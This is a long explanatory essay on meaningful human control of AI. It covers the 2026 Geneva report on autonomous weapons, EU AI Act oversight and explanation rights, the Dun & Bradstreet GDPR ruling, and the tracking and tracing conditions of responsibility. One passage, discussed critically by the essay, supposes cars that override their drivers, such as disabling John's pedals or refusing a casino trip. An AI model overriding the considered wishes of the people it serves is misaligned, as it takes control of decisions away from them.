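Italy made a similar case on 2 September, Hankyoreh 21 reports, arguing that people who understand how an autonomous system works and how it reaches its results are better able to find and counter possible biases. The magazine gives the example of a weapon trained to recognise soldiers with rifles, which might learn to look for people holding something long and thin, and then attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. Trials would reveal this mistake only if testers thought to include such objects. But if testers could find out why the weapon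 had correctly picked out a soldier, they might notice the problem before any civilian was in danger.

Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham replied that the terms were already used in AI and robotics, and offered definitions for weapons. Predictability meant being able to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Traceability meant recording, keeping and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Explainability meant understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under the same foreseeable conditions.

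The objection had some merit, because supporters of the clause wanted different things. Peru spoke of explaining effects, which a commander could do from test results, while Italy spoke of understanding how a system arrives at a result. The Nottingham definition of explainability could cover either. On a generous reading, thorough testing would satisfy it even if nobody knew why the system produced any given output. Still, states can define an unclear term instead of deleting it, and they already had a set of definitions to consider.

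### The report of 4 September 2026

The group adopted its report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. Hankyoreh 21 compared it with the June draft and found that it no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. Moon A-young, who heads the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO and followed the talks in Geneva, told the magazine that the removal weakens the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

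A more general requirement remained. When in den Bosch presented the report to member states the following week, he described its measures for reducing risk as based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This calls for knowledge of the weapons' effects and some knowledge of their limits, since nobody can foresee what a weapon will do in fog, for example, without knowing how well its sensors work in fog.

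The group also deleted the ban on using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. This was arguably a bigger change than deleting the four terms, because hardly anyone in the debate had questioned that a commander should be able to foresee a weapon's effects, whatever they thought about explanations.

Israel wanted the clause to mention only limiting effects. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require anyone to have foreseen the effects of the weapon itself for its use to be lawful. It added that unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States called the ban redundant, because another clause already said that states may use these weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria found the objections hard to understand. The ban had been in the text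 for a long time, no delegation had questioned it, and Austria thought it fully reflected existing law.

Israel has a point about the wording of existing law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines indiscriminate attacks partly as those whose effects people cannot limit as the protocol requires, and the definition does not mention anticipating those effects. In practice, limiting effects is difficult to separate from anticipating them. A commander can limit effects she has not foreseen only by setting very tight limits, and she has to form some expectation of civilian harm to judge whether it would be excessive. If the American objection is correct, the deletion changed nothing in law, but the ban would have made it clearer to weapons reviewers what to check.

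Hankyoreh 21 lists several other deletions, including the limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself, the review of later modifications, and the rule that a weapon may not substantially change its mission parameters without human approval. Part of that last rule may have survived. In a United Nations transcript from shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said that paragraph 36(d) did not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised, so the paragraph evidently still dealt with the subject in some way.

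Delegations also disagreed over changing "human judgement and control" in earlier drafts to "control and human judgement" in the adopted report. In 2025, Pakistan had described human judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether people have taken feasible precautions. It described human control as the ability to act on those judgements by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. Pakistan and Portugal wanted to keep the old order because, in the new one, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". A state could then argue that software may exercise the control while a person supplies the judgement.

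Even the agreed wording commits states to little. Türkiye recorded its understanding that "control and human judgement" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important for compliance with the law but wanted each state to decide on its form. PEACEMOMO had already helped organise an event during the session, with a title that referred to the retreat from "meaningful".

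The report's description of an autonomous weapon may make it harder to require that someone understand the weapon. Earlier drafts referred to functionally integrated components, while the adopted version refers to weapons and technological components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors and computers, one component may spot a target, another may confirm it and a third may attack it, and the combination can change with the circumstances. Under the new wording, it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. It is then difficult to test the weapon's limits or train someone to understand them.

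Reactions were mixed. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result fell well below its expectations because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still considered agreement on the core elements no small achievement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but gave states enough to start negotiating a treaty. The headline of a Spanish newspaper report, *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026), said that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them.

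### The Review Conference and the US-China talks

At the convention's Seventh Review Conference on 21 November, opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

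The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will not decide whether to make it binding until they have finished the draft. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase the expert group had avoided.

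In the same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The Trump administration calls AI "SI", short for "super intelligence".

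Neither government explained what the humans would have to know. Bessent's version requires only that they be involved, and a person who presses a button whenever a light goes on would meet that requirement. The Chinese version mentions control, but the negotiators in Geneva had just shown that governments can endorse control while meaning different things by it.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

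The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much more specific about what a human overseer should be able to do. It does not cover weapons, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps officials examine asylum claims.

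Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The measures must fit the risks, the system's degree of autonomy and the context. The provider has to enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
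- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- (c) interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

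Suppose a company uses a program that scores job applicants out of 100, and a personnel officer oversees it. Under clause (a) she needs knowledge of limits. She should know that the program is less accurate for people who trained abroad, and she should be able to notice if it suddenly starts rejecting everyone from one university. She also needs some knowledge of effects, since she cannot recognise unexpected performance without knowing what to expect. Clause (b) concerns her own limits more than the program's, because she might know that it makes mistakes and still stop checking it after a hundred good recommendations.

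Clause (c) is the hardest to classify. On a narrow reading, the officer interprets a score of 80 correctly if she knows what the number means. It might be the program's estimate of the applicant's chance of succeeding in the job, or the percentage of other applicants who scored lower. She can know this without knowing why this applicant got 80. On a broader reading, she also needs to know what produced the score, such as a gap in the applicant's employment, because otherwise she can't tell whether to trust it.

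The text slightly favours the narrow reading. It refers to the interpretation tools that are "available" and does not require the provider to create them. Article 13 is similar. It requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation using it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system cannot provide such information could therefore argue that it has nothing to describe.

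Clauses (d) and (e) give the overseer powers without requiring further knowledge, though the powers are less useful without that knowledge. The officer may override any score, but if she doesn't know what produced it, she has to decide whether to do so by assessing the applicant herself, or from a general sense of how often the program is wrong. The Act does not specify which scores she should override, and experiments are needed to find out whether people in her position catch errors.

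Clause (e) is closer to the Geneva measures on deactivation. It makes most sense for a system that acts continuously, such as software that controls a power grid. A stop button would help the engineer supervising that software, whereas the personnel officer can choose not to act on a recommendation.

Stricter rules apply to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In general, the deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The exceptions include law enforcement and border control, where other EU or national law may treat this requirement as disproportionate. The two people can check a match by comparing the pictures, without needing an explanation of how the software found it. Here the law requires an independent check instead of an understanding of the software's reasons, which works because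 people can judge the output directly. They could not directly check a prediction that someone will repay a loan.

Elsewhere, the Act expects other people to know how the system works. The provider must write technical documentation for regulators that covers the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them. The personnel officer does not have to see this documentation, although Article 26 requires her employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

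These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

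This requires knowing the reasons for a decision, but possibly not the reasons for the machine's output. If the personnel officer rejects an applicant, her employer might explain that the program ranked the applicant 40th, that she looked at the top 20, and that the applicant lacked a qualification the job needed. This explanation covers the program's role and the main elements of her decision, but not why the program ranked the applicant 40th. If she simply followed the ranking, it's hard to see how an explanation could be meaningful without the reasons for it.

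Article 86 still seems to apply from 2 August 2026 despite the postponement. However, the right it grants may be hard to use before December 2027, because it depends on the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

When a company uses someone's personal data to make a fully automated decision, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

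A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked for an explanation, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information. When she tried to enforce that decision, a Vienna court asked the EU court what the company had to tell her and whether it could withhold trade secrets.

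The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company might instead tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

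The ruling therefore distinguishes knowing the reasons for a result from knowing how the algorithm works. A customer who received the whole algorithm could in principle recompute her own score, but the company would still not have explained it. An inquiry that received every weight in the Harpy's neural network would be in the same position.

The court's suggestion is also easier to follow than it may sound, because the company could run its program again with a higher income or a longer history at the same address and see whether the answer changes. It can do this even if the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret. If the customer learns that she would have passed at an older age, she can argue that her age should not have counted. But this method shows only which facts made a difference in her case, and it may miss facts that nobody thought to vary. People still have to judge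 whether the program was right to give weight to the facts it used.

A company cannot withhold information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet believes the information is protected, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she can see. The authority or court may therefore learn more about the mechanism than the customer whose contract depended on it.

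To honor the customer's right, the company needs some way to explain individual results, since it cannot pass on reasons it has no way of finding out. The Geneva report retains no comparable duty, even though a mistake by a weapon does far more harm than one about a phone contract.

The table compares these texts. "No" means that a text contains no express requirement for that kind of knowledge.

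| Text | Effects | Limits | Reasons | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | Yes, for those responsible for using the weapon | Yes, through testing and training | No | No |
| Disputed clause in the drafts of June and July 2026 | Yes ("predictability") | Yes ("reliability") | On some readings of "explainability" | Partly, on the British reading of "traceability" |
| Geneva report, 4 September 2026 | Yes, in different circumstances | By implication | No | No |
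| US and Chinese statements, November 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Partly, so that overseers can notice unexpected performance | Yes | Only on a broad reading of "interpret" | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | Yes, for the affected person, though perhaps only the deployer's reasons | No |
| GDPR, as interpreted in case C-203/22 | No | No | Yes, for the affected person | No, and a formula alone is not enough |

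## How do the tracking and tracing conditions work, and what understanding do they demand?

A system can meet the tracking condition even if nobody can follow its reasoning, because tracking concerns how the system behaves. The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who proposed both conditions, describe this understanding mostly in terms of a system's capabilities and effects. Later writers disagree on whether it must also include the reasons for particular outputs.

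### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a compatibilist theory of human responsibility. Compatibilists think, though other philosophers disagree, that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as genes, upbringing and the state of the brain. This view suits a theory of machines because if responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causes, a person might lose responsibility for a decision whenever she handed it to a device.

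In 1998 the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. For her to have guidance control, the mechanism that led her to act, such as ordinary deliberation, must respond to reasons and be her own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a man with agoraphobia who sees someone in the street in need of help. He agrees that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes this extremely difficult, so he is not responsible for staying indoors in the way that a lazy neighbour would be.

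Ownership rules out cases like brainwashing, where a person may respond to reasons very well but someone else created the mechanism that guides her. A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. This means she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for those effects, and she has good evidence for both beliefs.

A person can be responsible for a process without being able to predict its result. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random, so she can't blame it for the outcome. She knows the two possible results but not which one will come up, or why.

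### Tracking

Fischer and Ravizza were describing processes inside one person's head. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that thinking can extend into the tools a person uses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to control, so if a commander acts through an autonomous weapon, the weapon is part of the mechanism that leads to her action. They ask whether the whole arrangement of people and machines responds to reasons, and whether it belongs to anyone.

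They borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it means for such an arrangement to respond to reasons. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. You go to make coffee when Federer reaches match point, and come back in time to see him win. But rain has stopped play, and the television is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Later the match resumes and he wins it. Your belief that he is the champion is true, and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed it even if he had lost. Nozick concludes that you did not know it, because your belief did not track the fact.

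The tracking condition applies this test to machines. A decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software and hardware lies between a person and the final effect. To do so, it must also respond to the relevant facts. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for managing crises, calls these two requirements reason-tracking and world-tracking.

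Suppose a commander will not attack if children are near the target. The system has to detect correctly whether children are present and hold fire if they are. If the people near the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, her reasons might change, and the system's behaviour would then have to change too.

A system can meet the tracking condition without anyone following its reasoning. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a column of mercury, which rises and falls with the temperature whether or not anyone explains it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not exclude machine learning, even though its outputs are often only probably right. They accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond.

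It can be hard to find out whether a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and made no mistakes. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program was tracking the snow rather than the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A tester could discover this by showing the program huskies in snow and wolves on grass, or by finding out which parts of each picture affected the answer. Varying the pictures doesn't require knowing why the program gives its answers, but the tester has to think of varying the snow. Italy raised the same problem in Geneva. So the words "demonstrably and verifiably" do require some understanding from whoever tests the system, though sufficiently varied tests might provide it.

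People can also make tracking easier without improving the machine. If self-driving cars cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can give the cars a separate lane. The cars then meet fewer situations where they would fail to respond to a moral reason. The limits diplomats discussed on the area and duration of weapon use work in much the same way.

An attack can be under meaningful human control and still be unlawful or wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage. They conclude that this case meets both the tracking and tracing conditions, because the weapon's behaviour responds to her reasons and she is plainly to blame.

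### Tracing

The idea of tracing comes from cases in which someone was not in control when the harm occurred but had been earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to anything at the moment of the crash, yet we blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, we would trace responsibility to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases that involve several people and an intelligent machine. Their condition requires at least one human, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who

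- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system is capable of and what effects its use may have in the world; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of these effects and their own role.

On its face, clause (a) requires knowing a system's effects and limits. A list that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, supports this reading. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider its range, accuracy and explosive power, and how well its operators are trained. She would also have to consider whether it can comply with the law in that battlespace, whether the mission needs closer supervision, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. Nothing on the list expressly requires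 her to know why the weapon would pick one target over another. Even so, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all of this just because official procedures require it.

Other passages are more demanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive tracing from ownership, which they think requires a person to properly understand and endorse the mechanism behind her action. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a person would lack the necessary understanding of a mercury thermometer if she had no idea that mercury expands and contracts, so they require at least a little knowledge of mechanism. But a nurse who has never heard of thermal expansion can still know when a thermometer is reliable and what to do about a fever, and it would be strange to excuse her from responsibility for a misreading because she didn't know how the thermometer works. *Epistemic Control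 and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the two conditions to scientific research, holds that tracing fails if one cannot understand how the behaviour unfolds.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves or someone needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. He thinks the framework is vague on purpose, so that designers can adapt it to different settings. He also quotes a later book in which Santoni de Sio says explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps.

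There is a good case for this flexibility, since a car and a program that screens job applicants need different kinds of supervision. The drawback is that two people can accept the tracing condition and still disagree about whether a commander may use a neural network that nobody can interpret. The answer depends partly on whether responsibility in general requires knowing why a system produces its outputs.

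The phrase "in a position to understand" also weakens the tracing condition, because a manager who never opened the test report was still in a position to understand it. This makes sense if the aim is to blame people for culpable ignorance, but a manager can't use an unread report to prevent accidents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing should ensure there are people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards.

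### Can a designer's understanding stand in for an operator's?

The wording of the tracing condition allows users to know little about a system, because the person who understands it may be anywhere in the chain of design and use. Most lift passengers, for example, know almost nothing about the machinery, and the engineers who build and inspect it answer for its safety.

Tracing responsibility is less simple when the operator has a job to do. Modern aircraft have systems that steer them away from collisions, and pilots normally defer to these systems in an emergency but can override them. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot must check beforehand whether the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do, or have others check it for him. If he could have checked but didn't, and then cannot avoid a crash, his responsibility traces back to that failure. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors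 and mechanics. If they did their work badly and he could not have known, the responsibility may trace back to them. Designers must not make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

The pilot doesn't need to know how the system detects other aircraft if an engineer does, but the pilot must know when to override it, because the engineer is not in the cockpit.

The knowledge and the sense of responsibility must also belong to the same person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training. Nobody satisfies both (a) and (b), so there is a responsibility gap even though no one meant any harm and all the necessary knowledge was available.

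In 2018 a self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a test driver was on board. Kozlovski points out that designating the test driver as the responsible person would not by itself achieve tracing. The driver would also need the right training, and the car would have to make it technically possible for her to act.

### A car that shares the driving

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the conditions to "dual-mode" cars, which can drive themselves or be driven by a person. They first consider an account of control from traffic psychology that divides driving into three levels: planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres, and operating the steering wheel and pedals. On that account, someone might count as in control merely by choosing the destination. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is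 too easy to meet, since the car may carry out the person's plan by processes that person neither understands nor controls.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also place the reasons to which a car should respond on a scale, according to how closely each one influences what the system does. They need a way to organise these reasons because one movement can have many. A car may steer right because the driver wants to leave the motorway. She wants to leave it because she is going home, and she wants to go home because an early night will help her do well at work.

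"Proximal" reasons, like the intention to brake or steer right, are simple and close to the act, while "distal" reasons, like a plan to get home safely, are more complex and further away. Laws, social norms and values are even more distal, and usually belong to governments or society rather than the driver. Only the order of the reasons matters, so a command to steer a rover on Mars is still the most proximal reason for the turn, even though it takes effect after about 14 minutes.

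In 2016 a Tesla Model S in its "autopilot" mode failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the driver. The mode required him to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Tesla argued that the car had performed within its limited capabilities and that the driver had not monitored it properly despite several warnings.

The car did well by the standard of proximal reasons, because it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But the driver also had a more distal reason, to arrive alive, and the car failed to respond to that. It did not detect the lorry. It also had no way to detect that the driver would not intervene, so it could not fall back on another plan, such as slowing down gradually and stopping in the emergency lane.

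Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more human control. A car with better automation might have carried out the driver's wishes more faithfully than one that relied on him to notice the lorry. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same pattern in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. An agent can respond perfectly to proximal reasons while failing to respond to distal ones.

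Tracing was also doubtful in the Tesla case. The driver may have had too little training or experience to know the car's limits, or his own limits as its supervisor, and the name "autopilot" may have misled him. More generally, a carmaker may know that its system fails in some situations and that drivers' attention wanders, yet shift all responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions that they accept without this knowledge.

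A system can meet the tracking condition but not the tracing condition. For example, a car might obey traffic law, follow its driver's plans and stop safely if she falls asleep. Its engineers know that it very occasionally fails to detect a parked vehicle, but this happens so seldom that the car meets any reasonable threshold of reliability and therefore passes tracking. However, the engineers regard accidents as the driver's responsibility, and the driver accepts that responsibility but has never heard of the problem. The car fails tracing because nobody both knows of the danger and expects to answer for an accident.

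The chief engineer might send a prototype onto a public road with nobody inside, knowing that it sometimes confuses white lorries with the sky and accepting that any accident will be her fault. She would meet the tracing condition. But the car would fail the tracking condition, because it cannot respond to her reason for avoiding a crash when a white lorry crosses its path. An attentive driver with a working brake might have changed this result, because the "system" includes the people in it, and the driver could have seen the lorry and braked.

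### Should distal reasons win?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple procedure for a car whose reasons conflict:

1. Act on a proximal reason unless a more distal one conflicts with it, in which case ignore it.
2. Among the reasons this allows, respond to the most proximal.

They illustrate it with two drivers. Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives herself home through thick fog. When she is about to hit a wrecked car she can't see, her own car swerves around it. The car overrides her intention to drive straight on, which conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John passes the same wreck in autopilot mode. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help.

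Lucy would probably approve of what her car does. John's case is more troubling, because his car overrides his considered wishes in favour of the law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they are not necessarily recommending such cars, and that other rules could give drivers more freedom. The procedure also ranks reasons by distance, but a more distal reason is not always more important. For example, a minor parking regulation is more distal than a driver's urgent wish to stop because her passenger is choking. To make the right choice, the car would need to respond to an even more distal reason, such as the value of life, and somebody would have to make sure that it did.

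Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the whole system has to respond to reasons, not the car alone, so the system can meet the tracking condition even if the car can't understand those reasons. A speed limiter, for example, doesn't understand society's reasons for a speed limit, but it responds to them because the people who designed it did.

### Four design properties

Engineers need something more specific than two philosophical conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who include engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, propose four properties of a system under meaningful human control:

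1. It has an explicit "moral operational design domain", and the AI stays within it. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which automation can operate. This domain would also specify where and how it ought to operate.
2. The humans and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the system, its surroundings and each other.
3. The people responsible have the ability and authority to control the system. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
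4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The requirement of compatible representations bears most directly on understanding. Psychologists call a person's internal picture of how something works a mental model. People use mental models to describe, explain and predict a system's behavior. When a driver shares control with an automated car, her mental model should cover who is doing which task, what the car can and cannot detect, and what will happen if she lets go of the wheel.

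Incompatible models can be dangerous even if each seems reasonable. If the driver thinks the car is steering, while the car's software has registered that she is, nobody is in control. This could happen in a car like one described in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), where full control passes back and forth depending on whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. She needs to know at every moment whether she or the car is steering, but not how the software calculates a steering angle.

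The car also needs a model of the driver, which should account for the fact that people get distracted and need time to take over. The Tesla in the 2016 crash had no adequate model of this kind. A driver who cannot reliably judge her own alertness needs a car that can detect when she is not alert, so some of the burden can move from the human to the machine.

Designers can improve a person's mental model of an AI system by providing training, clear displays and warnings, or by making the system's decision process easier to inspect. Which mental models matter depends on the task. In hiring, for example, the employer's, the applicants' and the software's criteria for competence need to be compatible. An employer who sees only a score may not realise that the software has learned to reward something else. Knowing the reasons behind the score can expose that disagreement.

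The property of ability and authority explains why understanding is not enough. A driver may have the legal authority to take over at any time and know exactly what the car is about to do wrong, but if the alarm sounds at the last second, she lacks the ability to prevent the crash. A manager who signs off on every recommendation from a hiring program has authority over the decision but makes little use of it.

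Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that their explicit links may demand more than the original tracing condition. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time. After any outcome, investigators should readily be able to identify the human decisions that led to it. This requires records of decisions about design, policy and use, and is harder when many people and devices contribute to one result. The links must also be "explainable", but they connect human decisions to the system's actions, so an investigator may be able to establish who approved the training data without being able to say why the network misread a particular image.

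All four properties come in degrees. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think a system that completely lacks any one of them is not under meaningful human control, but that a system could have all four and still fall short. They leave it to the people who know each setting to decide how much is enough.

Progress may be easier to measure for tracing than for tracking. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a method that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control over it. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture, because someone has to define the relevant human reasons and validate them for each system. He also notes that control can change after a car is sold, as drivers gain experience and manufacturers send software updates. An update can improve the car's tracking but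 leave the driver's mental model out of date, unless someone tells her what has changed.

### Whose reasons, and what kind?

Tracking requires a system to respond to the "relevant" reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say these must be human reasons but do not specify whose. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the word "reasons" is also ambiguous, since it can mean motivating reasons, which move someone to act, or normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

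Suppose a driver accelerates because she thinks the road ahead is clear, but a lorry is about to cross it. The car speeds up if it responds to her motivating reason, but brakes if it responds to her normative reasons.

Veluwenkamp notes that earlier writers on tracking usually had in mind intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. He thinks this is a mistake, because the theory of responsibility behind tracking depends on normative reasons. A drug addict acts on powerful desires, which are motivating reasons, but she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. This is why theorists like Fischer and Ravizza say she is not in control.

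This correction also makes it harder to use tracking to identify who is responsible. Supporters of the framework often assume that tracking helps with this because the person whose reasons the system follows is the one in control. But on many moral theories, normative reasons are the same for everyone. A classical utilitarian, for example, thinks that everyone has reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. If so, the driver, the designer and the regulator all have the same reasons, and the fact that a car responds to them doesn't single out any of these people. Even if a weapon always chose the option that kills the fewest people, we couldn't tell from that rule who should answer for an unjust killing.

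Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters of the framework could deny that normative reasons are the same for everyone, but they would then have to reject several popular moral theories. They could let systems track motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but they would then lose the support of the theory of responsibility. The third option, which he prefers, is to keep normative reasons and give up the idea that tracking identifies who is responsible. Tracking would then ensure that the system behaves well, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible for its behavior.

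This solution is tidy, but it makes the vagueness of tracing more serious. If only tracing connects a person to the harm, then whether she is connected to it depends heavily on what she has to understand.

Kozlovski objects that a system should not always refuse to act on bad motives. Most people would want a car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed. But suppose a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to lose his child's college fund. Terrible as the plan is, it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Kozlovski suggests that a moral operational design domain could help by specifying that the car should not evaluate its passengers' reasons for choosing a destination.

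Veluwenkamp could also reply that the passenger's freedom to run his own life is a normative reason for the car to obey. The casino case would then not be a counterexample, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh his freedom against his child's interests. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

### When reasons do not settle the matter

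Even if everyone agreed on the relevant reasons, those reasons might not point to a single right action. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, but for many people it would not.

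Suppose an army officer faces a mutiny by unpaid soldiers. He could negotiate with them or punish them, and he has to weigh justice against speed, and deterrence against reconciliation. A computer could assign a number to each consideration and calculate an answer. Kozlovski finds this absurd because these values have no common unit. More data or computing power would not reveal a best response, since there may not be one.

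He argues that none of the existing proposals for tracking deals with this problem. Normative reasons can leave a choice open, as they do for the clarinettist. A moral operational design domain excludes some options but may leave several reasonable ones. Assigning each reason a numerical value on the proximity scale would require inventing the missing unit.

The last criticism is only partly fair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that proximity is not an absolute value and that only the order of reasons matters. But ordering the reasons doesn't remove the difficulty, because justice and reconciliation are both distal and the scale doesn't determine which should prevail.

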